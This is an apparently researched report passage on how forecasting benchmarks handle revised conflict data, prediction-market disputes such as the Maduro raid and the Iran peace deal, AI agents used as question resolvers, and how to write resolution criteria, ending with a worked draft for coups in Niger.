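Unlike ACLED, UCDP publishes its provisional and final data separately. The provisional data, UCDP Candidate, come out monthly, and the final data come out yearly. Högbladh (2026) explains in *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* that the monthly version has looser inclusion rules so that coders can publish without further research. The final version will leave out some of the monthly version's events and add others.

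A provisional UCDP count can be too high as well as too low. The final data include fighting between two parties only if it killed at least 25 people in some year, while the monthly data have no such threshold. If a new rebel group and an army kill twelve people in their first clashes, the monthly count includes the deaths, but the final count leaves them out unless the fighting reaches the threshold. Adding up the monthly files can also count deaths twice, because an event that lasts from 30 January to 2 February appears in both months.

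In the provisional data, coders mark each event as "clear" or attach a warning, for example that the number of deaths is likely to change or that the source may be biased. Each event also has a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths. A resolver could check whether the answer changes when the doubtful events are left out, and wait only if it does.

Högbladh doesn't say what share of provisional events survive, but researchers could calculate it because each event keeps its identification number across versions and every monthly release since January 2018 is still available.

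Forecasting contests already mix final and provisional data. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), competitors forecast deaths in armed conflict for the year starting in July 2024. They had final data up to 2023 and provisional data for the first four months of 2024, so their most recent data could still change.

### When the forecaster sees the corrected data

Revisions can also distort a backtest by giving a model better information than anyone had on the date of the forecast. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Aygün and colleagues reported that an AI system called ERA beat the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions by 11%. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) traced virtually all of that gain to revisions. ERA used the corrected figures, while the teams behind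 the combined forecast had only the first reports.

Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure available at the time was later revised. Where the revision was 1% or less, the two methods were equally accurate. Where it was more than 25%, ERA's error was 31% lower. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the reported difference. The finding is about the test rather than the method. In the following season, a revised version of ERA forecast in real time and ranked first for all three diseases in the contest.

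A backtest about coups could have the same problem. Researchers might ask a model about January 2024 and let it look up base rates in the Cline Center's 2026 release. Even if they removed all later events, the model would still see older events that coders added only in 2025 and 2026, after re-examining other lists. The effect would probably be small for successful coups and larger for plots, the category that has grown most.

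### Settle early, wait, pin or re-score

A benchmark can deal with revisions in four ways, each of which has a cost.

The quickest way to settle a question is to use provisional data. Good Judgment Open will settle its question about deaths in Africa during 2026 no sooner than 12 January 2027, eleven days after the last week of data ends. For its Libya question, *Between 20 June 2025 and 20 October 2025, how many total fatalities* (2025), the gap could be as short as four days. Settling this early produces an undercount, which favours models that forecast low numbers. The undercount matters less for deaths over a long period than for events in one month. If the last month of a year is 30% short, the yearly total is only about 2.5% short, and reports of deadly events tend to arrive sooner. Early settlement is therefore reasonable for the Africa question unless the total is close to the boundary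 between two answers.

Waiting to resolve a question gives coders time to finish. The RAND Forecasting Initiative took 25 days to resolve *From 1 August 2022 to 31 July 2023, will ACLED record 1,000* (2022), a question about deaths in Israel, Gaza and the West Bank. ACLED's delays in Africa suggest that 20 weeks would be safer for monthly counts, and the Cline Center's updates can take a year. By then developers may have replaced the models that made the forecasts. There is also no date after which the records stop changing, as the corrections to Palma and to Brazil in 1945 show.

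Late reports mostly add events, so a benchmark could resolve a question as "yes" as soon as the count passes a fixed threshold and wait only before resolving one as "no". But the early results would then contain too many "yes" answers, and models that forecast high probabilities would lead until the "no" answers arrived.

Version pinning means naming in advance the exact release that will settle a question. This works well with UCDP, whose monthly releases have predictable numbers, so a question about December 2026 can already name release 26.0.12. UCDP's API also requires a version number in every request and guarantees that the same request will always return the same data. The Cline Center's release numbers are harder to predict. ACLED's weekly file changes constantly, so a benchmark that pins it has to save its own copy. Pinning also preserves any mistakes in the chosen release, so a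 question pinned to the Cline Center's first release of 2026 would have kept the wrong label for Guinea-Bissau.

The last option is to score the forecasts on an early release, re-score them on a later one and publish both results, so that readers can see how much the scores changed. Suppose 5 of 250 dataset questions change from no to yes as late reports arrive. The average Brier score of a model that gave all five a probability of 0.3 would worsen by 0.008, while the score of a model that gave them 0.5 would stay the same. This 0.008 change is larger than the 0.006 gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini in the tests by Bosse and colleagues.

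The drawback is that a benchmark has two rankings, and developers will quote whichever makes their models look better. The benchmark can limit this by announcing in advance which one is official. It also has to save the data behind each score, but it already stores the forecasts, so the extra work is small. Of the four options, only this one measures how much the revisions matter.

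## What happens when a person or a machine must rule on an unclear case?

When everyone knows what happened but the resolution criteria don't make clear how to classify it, waiting for more data doesn't help, and somebody has to rule. Benchmarks that take their questions from forecasting platforms usually take the platforms' rulings too, so their scores depend partly on how each platform handles disputes.

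### Staff, a committee and a token vote

On Metaculus, administrators make the final decision and can leave a question unscored. Kalshi, a prediction market overseen by US regulators, also decides outcomes internally. According to Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, its operations team checks each outcome against a source the contract named in advance, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases.

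Polymarket hands the job to UMA, a cryptocurrency protocol, which works in four steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit.
2. For a set period, between two hours and two days, anyone can challenge the answer.
3. If nobody does, the answer becomes final.
4. If the dispute continues, holders of the UMA token vote, usually within two to four days. Votes count in proportion to the tokens behind them, and holders who vote for the losing answer forfeit tokens.

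The penalty discourages careless voting, but it also gives holders a reason to vote for the answer they expect to win, even if they read the rules differently.

Few answers go to a vote. Kota puts the share of disputed proposals at about 1.5%. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that 558 of the 140,582 markets on Polymarket up to October 2025, or 0.4%, were disputed. Traders had put $972 million into the disputed markets. Sports accounted for 31.5% of the disputes, politics for 20.4% and cryptocurrency for 16.7%. A benchmark may well have a higher share of disputes than 0.4%, because some benchmarks choose heavily traded questions, and several of the most heavily traded ones have ended in a dispute.

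### Was the capture of Maduro an invasion?

On 3 January 2026, US special forces seized Nicolás Maduro at his compound in Caracas. Polymarket had several contracts on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, each with a different deadline. Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?* reproduces their rules, which count only a US military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". According to Quartz, traders had wagered more than $10.5 million on the 2026 deadlines.

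After the raid, Polymarket published a clarification saying that a mission to capture Maduro and leave did not qualify. President Trump had said the United States would "run" Venezuela, but he had also referred to talks with the Venezuelan government, and Polymarket held that the remark was not enough by itself. The price of a "yes" fell below 5%. Some traders accused the company of changing the meaning of the bet after the fact, and one called it absurd not to count a military incursion and the kidnapping of a head of state as an invasion.

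The traders relied on the ordinary meaning of the contract's title, while Polymarket applied the narrower test in its rules. The rules were public before the raid, and a force that leaves with its prisoner does not obviously intend to control territory. But a test of intention is hard to apply when the president who ordered the operation says he will run the country. Under the rules, the contract was to be resolved by a consensus of credible sources, but this helped little because journalists report what happened without applying Polymarket's test.

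The January and March contracts, with $8.4 million and $2.8 million in trading, both resolved no. Struct's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by December 31, 2026?* shows a third contract, which covers events from 3 November 2025, including the day of the raid. It would have resolved yes at once if the raid had counted, but it stayed open. A benchmark that used all three contracts would have three answers that depend on the same clarification.

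Bets on other contracts tied to the same raid paid out. Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026) reports that a new account turned about $30,000 into more than $436,000 by betting that Maduro would leave power. Fortune (2026) lists "U.S. Forces in Venezuela" among the successful bets of a US soldier whom prosecutors accuse of trading on classified plans. To score well on all three contracts, a model that foresaw every detail of the raid would still have had to give "invade" a low probability and the other two high ones.

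### When is a peace deal permanent?

A larger dispute followed in June over Polymarket contracts on whether the United States and Iran, then at war, would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. The rules, reproduced in Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*, count any agreement that explicitly indicates hostilities have ended or will permanently cease, but exclude explicitly temporary agreements.

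On Sunday 14 June the two governments announced a deal. By the next day, traders had put more than $345 million into the contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). According to 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, somebody proposed "yes" as the outcome on Sunday night, and UMA token holders quickly challenged it. The challengers said that nobody had signed anything and that the deal reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days. Supporters of "yes" quoted Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, who had called the deal an immediate and permanent end to military operations.

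The earliest disputed deadline was 15 June. Two days later, Trump called the deal a memorandum of understanding and said the United States would resume bombing if he didn't like it, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*.

The contracts resolved yes. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) puts the total wagered at almost $480 million and reports that the memorandum commits both sides to 60 days of negotiations towards a final agreement, which the losing traders cite as proof that the deal was temporary. The ruling is defensible because the definition depends on an agreement's wording about the fighting, and an interim deal can end the fighting for good while leaving other issues open. But a yes required an explicit statement, and the strongest one supporters cited was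 a third country's description of the deal.

The Iran vote also shows how few people can decide such a question. Bloomberg calculated that nine wallets hold more than half of the tokens used in UMA votes, according to 杨. The Iran dispute had 565 voters, and a trader who lost money on it estimates that the seven largest cast over half the votes. At least three wallets that had bet on "yes" also voted for it, which UMA's rules allow. This does not prove that the answer was wrong, but it means people with a financial interest can help set an answer that a benchmark later treats as the truth.

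Trading continues while UMA settles a dispute, so the price reflects how traders expect the vote to go as well as what they think of the event. ForecastBench's original design scores open market questions against the crowd's forecast, so during a dispute it scores models partly against a forecast of the vote.

### Disputes over a suit and a date

Ordinary words can be hard to apply too. Wen and colleagues describe a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. It drew over $200 million. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Nobody disputed what he had worn, but traders disagreed about whether it was a suit. Some said it was, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. Traders proposed and challenged both answers, and the token holders chose "no". UMA's co-founder, Hart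 Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation.

The dispute over Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was mostly about facts. Traders had bet more than $115 million on whether he would be "out" by 28 February 2026, the day the war began. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported that on 3 March traders were still arguing over the timeline of the attack. A reliable record of the time of death would help a great deal here.

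Platforms can also rule differently on the same event. In February 2026, Kalshi called the rapper Cardi B's appearance at the Super Bowl ambiguous while Polymarket paid out, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. A benchmark that used Kalshi's ruling could therefore score the same forecast differently from one that used Polymarket's.

### Three Gemini agents and a tiebreaker

Token votes and committees are too slow and expensive for a benchmark with thousands of questions. A person who carefully resolved questions for Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch, with AI help, took 13 minutes per question on average. At that rate, all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours. The researchers used AI agents instead. Three ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, two with identical instructions and one with different ones. The three disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent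 running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made the final decision on those. When two of the Gemini agents agreed, Opus sided with them 74% of the time.

An expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. The AI system had given one "yes" that should have been "no", one "no" that should have been "yes", and two answers to questions that it should have annulled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

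The system's accuracy of about 95% is good, but it was much worse at recognising questions that had no answer. The expert wanted to annul three of the 100 questions, and the system had annulled only one of those. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of all 1,499 questions, or roughly 58, needed annulling. The system annulled five, which is fewer than the 16 or so at the low end of their range (1.1%).

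All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing. Opus reviewed a question only if the Gemini agents disagreed, so the system could not annul any of the 1,368 questions on which they agreed. The agents were most likely to miss a question that should have been annulled when they all made the same mistake.

The human check provides little evidence about disputes over meaning. The data were missing in all three cases that the expert wanted to annul. Even if a random sample of 100 questions contains no disputes over meaning, they could still affect up to about 3% of the full set, or around 45 questions.

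### Why an AI resolver tends to give an answer

Bosse and colleagues attribute the lack of annulments to Gemini's tendency to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allow the source. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December 2025. To answer it, a resolver has to know what the pages showed during that period. Gemini based its ruling on a "last updated" date inside the period, which it saw on the current page. Depending on its instructions, Opus either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found saved copies of the pages in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

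The Gemini agents also did badly when the answer depended on something not having happened. They wrongly resolved a question on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, because they gave too much weight to a lack of search results. The list is a searchable database, and most AI agents struggle with sites that require filling in forms.

This habit should do little harm on questions about successful coups, since a new government in any capital makes the news. It is riskier for plots and small mutinies, which the main newspapers often miss. An agent that finds nothing about a plot will probably rule "no", even if the Cline Center's coders later find two sources and list it.

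The design of a resolver can make the problem worse. Kota's AI resolvers had to return "yes" or "no" with a confidence score, and a tied vote counted as "no". This format lets a model report low confidence but not that the criteria don't cover the case. Kota also cites research suggesting that training on human feedback can reward answers that sound plausible but are wrong. A ruling with a clear reason sounds more plausible than an admission that the rules don't settle the question.

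### How much agreement between AI resolvers proves

The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent on 100 to 102. Some of the agreement between the first two therefore came from their shared instructions. All three also used the same model.

Majority voting among agents corrects random errors well, but not errors the agents share. If each agent reads a report correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 99.3% of the time. But suppose the question is whether Tunisia had a coup in 2021 under Powell and Thyne's definition. The right answer is "no", because President Saied was the sitting executive. Suppose also that the model was trained on many articles that call his actions a coup, so it rules "yes" 95% of the time. One agent is then right 5% of the time, and a majority of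 three is right only 0.7% of the time. All three agree in about 86% of attempts, almost always on the wrong answer. Their agreement mostly reflects how the model reads the word "coup", so it is poor evidence of what the question means.

Having models from different companies vote on a question improves accuracy only slightly. Kota had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions using the same search results. Each was right on 81% to 82% of them. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 91%, but it was right on only 83%. Meta's model was wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek's got wrong. The shared search results probably explain part of this overlap, since a misleading article misled every model that read it.

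When the models debated, with each able to read the others' reasoning and change its answer, accuracy fell to 76%. Kota attributes the drop to confident but wrong models persuading ones that had been right. All three models were small or dated, so the accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do.

Agreement was still useful for finding easy questions. When Kota ranked the questions by whether the models agreed and how confident they were, accuracy on the top 47% was 97.9%. This supports sending the rest to a person. It doesn't show that agreement is reliable on contested definitions, because few of those are likely to be questions on which all three models were confident.

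### AI rulings on disputed markets

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) collects results on ordinary markets. In a test by Chainlink Labs, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the right answer on 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket markets, and on 99.7% of the sports questions. People who propose answers to UMA are right 98.2% of the time. UMA's Truth Bot was right 75% of the time, though many of its errors came from answering before the deadline. Kota reports about 90% accuracy for the same bot.

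Wen and colleagues tested harder cases by asking five models to rule on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since been resolved. They told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Matched UMA's ruling | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
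| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These are high figures for disputed cases, but they measure only agreement with the token holders. A model can match the token holders because both read the rules carefully or because both followed the same news coverage. It is also hard to stop a model that searches the web from finding later reports, so some models may have seen the ruling itself.

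The table also shows that a model can give the same answer every time and still disagree with UMA. Qwen Max disagreed with UMA on 28 markets but changed its answer between runs on only 10, so on at least 18 markets it gave the same answer three times and UMA ruled otherwise. Comparing the three runs would not have flagged those markets for review.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time on a set where guessing would get 50%, and GPT-4o was right 40% of the time. Wen and colleagues go too far in concluding that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports, and that the clarity of the wording is not decisive. "Invade", "permanent" and "suit" each caused a dispute once something happened that the word didn't clearly cover, and such words can cause disputes even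 if a model fails to spot them beforehand.

An AI resolver might also favour a forecaster built on the same model, since both are likely to interpret an unclear rule the same way. Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the best forecaster in the tests by Bosse and colleagues, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5 (lower is better). This bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The human check implies about 30 wrong yes-or-no answers in the full set. To produce the gap, about 23 of them would have to favour Gemini, with the two models' forecasts 0.5 apart each time, and none could favour GPT-5.

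### What annulment does to a score

The annulment rates that researchers quote count different things.

| Questions | Share annulled | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues, AI resolver | 0.3% | Questions that the system annulled |
| Bosse and colleagues, human check | About 3.9% (range 1.1% to 8.4%) | Questions that a careful person would annul |
| Metaculus | About 8% | Questions that Metaculus annulled |

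Bosse and colleagues read too much into the comparison between 4% and 8% when they take it as a sign that their questions are at least as good as human-written ones. The range for their own set rests on three questions out of 100, so it includes 8%. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* attributes the Metaculus figure to "ambiguity or other issues", which could include planned annulments, as when Metaculus wrote two versions of its coup question for two possible situations in Venezuela. A resolver can also produce a low rate by forcing answers onto questions that had none, as with the 0.3%.

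Annulment protects forecasters from arbitrary rulings, but it changes what the average score measures. Suppose two models both have a Brier score of 0.12 on 92 clear questions. On eight unclear ones, model C answers 0.95 each time and model D answers 0.5. If a resolver rules on all eight and half come out as yes, C scores 0.147 over the full set and D scores 0.130. If the resolver annuls them, both score 0.12, so the average no longer reflects C's overconfidence or D's recognition that the questions were uncertain. The 0.016 difference that annulment removes is larger than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

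Annulling unclear questions also makes a benchmark look easier, because both models score better without them. A benchmark that annuls 8% of its questions can therefore have better scores than one that annuls none, even with the same models and events.

Annulling unclear cases also changes the best forecast, because annulled questions are not scored. In the earlier example, a country has a 2% chance of a successful coup this year and a 6% chance of a failed uprising with unclear aims, like the one in Niger in August 2026. If the resolver would count such an uprising as a coup half the time, the best forecast is 5%. If the resolver would always annul the question after one, the remaining possibilities add up to 94%, and the best forecast is 0.02/0.94, or 2.1%. A model that predicts such an uprising should give a lower probability of a coup on a platform that annuls unclear cases than on one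 that always rules.

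## How should resolution criteria be written?

When a question's writer leaves something open, committees, token holders or AI agents have to rule on it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking a draft with the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A draft passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could say whether events had met the criteria. "Will there be a coup in Niger in 2026?" fails because a clairvoyant who watched all of the August fighting in Niamey, and knew what each soldier wanted, would still have to ask whether failed attempts count.

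### The parts of a criterion

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Conditions that make a case count | Two careful forecasters predict different events |
| Borderline cases, with an answer for each | The resolver decides them later, when people have money or rankings at stake |
| Time window and time zone | An event near midnight belongs to two different years |
| Success threshold | Nobody can say whether a two-day takeover succeeded |
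| Named source and version | Sources disagree, or coders change the entry after the ruling |
| Fallback source | The source closes and the question never resolves |
| Meaning of silence | A missing entry could mean that nothing happened or that nobody has looked |
| Date of the ruling | The resolver rules on half-finished data, or waits for ever |
| Person or body that rules | Somebody with a stake in the answer decides it |
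| Grounds for annulment | The resolver forces an answer, or drops a question because it is awkward |

Some of these parts are associated with fewer disputes. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) analysed the rules of 529,408 Polymarket contracts, of which 1,634 had ended in a formal dispute. After adjusting for other features, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for contracts with no identifiable source as for contracts settled by an automatic feed. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds. Among contracts that covered contingencies such as a postponement or a missing source, those that covered more of them had lower odds.

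These are associations, and hard topics may produce both hard-to-read rules and disputes, so simpler rules might prevent fewer disputes than the figures suggest. The figures are still evidence against the conclusion by Wen and colleagues that the clarity of the wording is not decisive.

Resolution criteria should describe what people did, because the words they use afterwards are a poor guide. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against questions that depend on somebody saying a particular phrase, such as when a losing candidate will "concede", because a public figure under pressure will choose vaguer words. Niger's defence minister did this in August.

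Borderline cases are easiest to settle before one occurs. The creator of a Manifold question, *How many more coups and/or attempts will there be* (2024), relied on English Wikipedia's list and excluded articles with "allegations" in the title. The rules didn't mention self-coups. After South Korea's president declared martial law that December, the creator added that self-coups would count, which hurt anyone who had forecast on the narrower reading. Metaculus sometimes clarifies an open question, mostly when it has not been open long or its criteria contradict each other, and it weighs the harm to people who have already forecast.

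A question that names a source can be about the source or about the world. "When will the WHO announce that the pandemic has ended?" is about the source. "Will 2021 be the hottest year on record according to NASA?" is about the climate, and NASA's data is only a convenient way to measure it. Metaculus assumes a question is about the world unless the writer stresses otherwise. That default works for temperature, which everyone understands the same way, but a coup question has no agreed true answer apart from what the datasets record, so its writer has to say which kind it is. If a question names no source, the resolver has to choose one. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excluded a Kalshi contract from its tests because the rankings of AI models that could have settled it sometimes differ on the same day, so the result depended on which one Kalshi picked.

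*Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?*, also on Manifold, has both a fallback rule and a silence rule. Its criteria, copied from Metaculus, resolve yes for a country if a majority of 14 named organisations, from Reuters to Iran's PressTV, unambiguously report a successful coup. Outlets based in that country don't count, because plotters often seize the media. A coup in Britain would remove three of the 14, and six of the other eleven would have to report it. Under the fallback rule, outlets that close drop off the list, and Metaculus replaces them only if five or more have gone. Under the silence rule, the answer is no unless a first search finds stories about a coup.

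Because eight of the 14 outlets must report an event, an outlet's silence counts as a "no" vote. The list includes the *Jerusalem Post* and the Institute for the Study of War, which may not cover a coup in a small country such as São Tomé and Príncipe. Still, a question that resolves no by default is better than one that has no way to resolve no. Metaculus warns that some questions can realistically only resolve yes or be annulled, which gives forecasters a reason to lean towards yes whatever they believe.

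Resolution criteria also need to specify how to treat forecasts made between an event and the ruling on it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about coups in Africa stayed open if a coup's success was unclear at first. RAND then dated the resolution back to the day the coup began and ignored later forecasts. Otherwise, anyone could have waited until soldiers controlled the capital and received a nearly perfect score.

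Metaculus administrators normally decide how a question resolves, but for the questions Metaculus considers most important, the criteria can name a "resolution council", an individual or group with that authority.

### A criterion for Niger

The following draft uses Powell and Thyne's rules because they are short and the two researchers update their list often. It covers the questions (a) "Will there be a coup attempt in Niger in 2026?" and (b) "Will there be a successful coup in Niger in 2026?"

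1. A coup attempt is an illegal, visible attempt by soldiers, members of the security forces or government officials to remove whoever is governing Niger at the time.
2. These do not count: a mutiny over pay or conditions; a plot that the authorities uncover before anyone acts; a ruler's seizure of extra powers; a removal led by foreign forces.
3. The attempt must begin in 2026, Niamey time (UTC+1).
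4. It succeeds if the perpetrators, or people acting for them, hold power for seven days. The seventh day may fall in January 2027.
5. On 1 March 2027 the organisers will save a copy of Powell and Thyne's list of coups. An entry for Niger in 2026 coded 1 (failed) or 2 (successful) settles (a) as yes, and a 2 settles (b) as yes. The list overrides clauses 1 to 4 if they conflict.
6. If Powell and Thyne have updated the list since 8 January 2027 and it has no such entry, both answers are no.
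7. If they have not updated it, or it is offline, three named people who have not forecast on the question will apply clauses 1 to 4 to reports by Reuters, AFP and the Associated Press. The majority decides. If there are no reports of an attempt, both answers are no.
8. The organisers will announce the ruling by 15 March 2027, and later changes to the list will not affect it.
9. The organisers will annul a question only if clause 7 applies and the reports leave a fact unclear on which the answer depends.

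The table tests the draft on five invented cases, assuming that Powell and Thyne's coders follow their published rules.

| Case | (a) Attempt | (b) Success | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers seize an airbase, demand back pay and return to barracks after a deal | No | No | Clause 1: nobody tried to remove the ruler; clause 2 confirms it |
| The government arrests ten officers and announces that it has foiled a plot | No | No | Clause 2: nobody had acted |
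| The ruler abolishes the courts and takes over their powers | No | No | Clause 2: the ruler is the perpetrator |
| Officers detain the ruler and form a government; loyal troops restore him two days later | Yes | No | Clause 4: two days is less than seven |
| Foreign commandos capture the ruler and fly him abroad | No | No | Clause 2: foreigners led the removal |

Under the Cline Center's rules, the last three cases would probably all count as successful coups, so clause 7 doesn't name the center's registry as the fallback. Metaculus normally replaces a defunct source with a "functional equivalent", but no other coup list is equivalent to Powell and Thyne's, so switching lists would change the question.

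Of the five, a mutiny is the hardest to distinguish from a coup. Powell and Thyne give the example of Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over poor food rations, which they call a mutiny because nobody directly challenged the prime minister. Niger's soldiers went further in August by attacking the presidential palace. Powell and Thyne recorded this as a coup attempt, so (a) will resolve yes if the entry remains after the substantial revisions they have announced. If the list were offline, the three people in clause 7 would have to work out what the soldiers wanted and might well have to annul the question. Question (b) resolves no either way, because Tchiani stayed in office. For a writer who only wants to know whether the government will fall, (b) is the better question because its answer seldom depends on anybody's motives.

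In a sixth case, a bodyguard shoots the ruler dead over a private grudge. Clause 1 appears to count this as an attempt, because the bodyguard is a soldier and the act is illegal, visible and aimed at the ruler. But Powell and Thyne leave out assassinations without a wider conspiracy and an attempt to take over the government. Forecasters who read only the draft would expect a yes, but the question would resolve no under clause 5, so clause 2 should also exclude lone assassins.

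The time zone matters only when an event happens within hours of the deadline. A coup that began in Niamey at 00:30 on 1 January 2027 would fall in 2026 under Metaculus' default of Coordinated Universal Time, but a coder would probably record the local date, which is in 2027.

Clause 6 addresses the lack of rows in event lists for countries where nothing happened. The codebook that Powell and Thyne published in 2011 also describes a file with one row per country and year, in which 0 means no attempt, along with the date of the latest upload. Such a file is a better source for questions that will mostly resolve no. Outsiders could check the copy saved under clause 5 against the archive of old versions on Powell and Thyne's page.

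### Four designs

The draft lets one dataset decide and uses a panel as a backup. Three other designs are possible.

| Design | Clarity | Cost | What forecasters gain by doing | Relevance to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset decides | High once the entry appears, but the definition is in a codebook | Lowest | Learning the coders' habits | Good if users share the dataset's definition |
| Stated conditions, and a resolver judges | High for listed cases, lower for the rest | Minutes per question, more in a dispute | Reading closely and predicting the resolver | Good, because the writer can fit the conditions to the users |
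| A separate question for each definition | Highest | More questions to forecast and settle | Giving an honest probability for each | Best: users pick the one they need |
| Several datasets, with fractional answers | The rule is clear, but the resulting number is not | Waiting for the slowest dataset | Predicting the share of datasets that list the event | Weak |

A single dataset suits questions that a program writes in bulk, such as those on protest counts that Karger and colleagues generated for ForecastBench.

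Under the RAND question on Africa, a coup succeeded if the new rulers controlled the government and military and kept their authority "without immediate and significant resistance". This wording lets a resolver use common sense about a chaotic week but sets no number of days, so two fair-minded resolvers could disagree about a two-day takeover that met no resistance until the second evening.

Metaculus advises asking several questions about a subject that fails the clairvoyance test. For example, it suggests replacing the question of whether the United States will decline as a world power with questions about whether the country will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will lose its place as the main reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP. For Niger, the set might be (a), (b) and a third question on auto-coups. Asking several questions also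 exposes incoherent forecasts before anything happens, such as a 5% chance of a successful coup but only a 3% chance of any attempt.

The drawback is that the questions overlap, so one successful coup resolves both (a) and (b) as yes. A benchmark with three questions for each of 190 countries therefore has 570 questions but provides far less evidence than 570 independent questions would. Averaging each country's three scores before averaging across countries stops one event from counting several times.

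Fractional answers are the least familiar of the four designs. If two of three datasets list an event, the answer is 2/3, and a forecast of p scores (p − 2/3)². More generally, let m be the share of datasets that list the event. Scoring p separately against each dataset and averaging gives

(p − m)² + m(1 − m).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so fractional answers rank models in the same order as averaging their scores over the datasets. In the earlier invented benchmark of 200 questions, model H gave the four contested cases 0.5, N gave them 0.1 and W gave them 0.6. If one of two datasets counts those cases, their answer is 0.5, and the scores are 0.0052 for H, 0.0054 for W and 0.0084 for N. H now ranks first, which it never did under a single definition. Fractional answers therefore remove the advantage of betting on one definition.

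Resolving a question to the share of datasets that list an event makes forecasts hard to interpret. A forecast of 0.5 could mean an even chance of a coup that every dataset would list, or a certain uprising that half of them would list. A diplomat would respond differently to the two. The datasets also borrow from each other, so two that share an entry may reflect a single judgment.

For coups, separate questions are the best choice, each with a pinned source and a fallback like those in the Niger draft. They add little work because only contested cases need human judgement. The invented benchmark has four such cases. An expert resolving questions for Bosse and colleagues took 13 minutes on average, so at that rate the four would take less than an hour. Fractional answers could still supply a single summary score, as long as the benchmark also publishes the separate scores.

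### Writing criteria in bulk

Writing nine clauses by hand is feasible for Niger but not for a thousand unrelated questions. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch automated the work by generating far more questions than they needed and discarding most of them. They started with 1,800 news articles found through GDELT (a database of world news), 200 found through Media Cloud (a similar service), and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. An AI agent with web access proposed several rough questions from each text, and another agent expanded each one into a full question with background and criteria.

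Under its published instructions, the second agent had to define every important term, give a start date as well as an end date, and name a source that was certain to exist on the day of the ruling. It could name a regular publication but not a one-off report that a consultancy might never write. If a concept was too vague to define, the agent could substitute a measurable part of it. The prompt's example replaces a war between China and Taiwan with one side firing more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is much easier to define than "war".

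Separate agents then checked each draft. To check for ambiguity, they assessed whether the terms, dates and thresholds were exact, whether a technicality could produce an answer against the spirit of the question, and how likely ten people were to agree after reading the source. To check for resolvability, they had to open the source, confirm that it was free and had the right column, and report the current value. To pass, a question needed the top mark, "great", for both quality and clarity, and a "very certainly yes" for whether an AI agent could resolve it, which meant a chance above 95%. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 of the 14,073 drafts remained, or about 11%.

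Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) reported a similar attrition rate in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* for questions about events that had already happened. One model wrote about 745,000 draft questions from 248,000 news articles, each with a source, a date and an answer format. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't unambiguously support the answer, and later filters reduced the set to 52,183. These questions were easier to check because the answers were known, whereas FutureSearch's agents had to anticipate how a question might go wrong before anyone knew what would happen.

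Outside forecasters still found flaws in FutureSearch's questions. Of the 149 they rated, they rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and 25 as trivial or uninteresting. The paper reports that they accepted 122, but that would bring the total to 159. Its acceptance rate of 75.2% matches 112, which gives the correct total.

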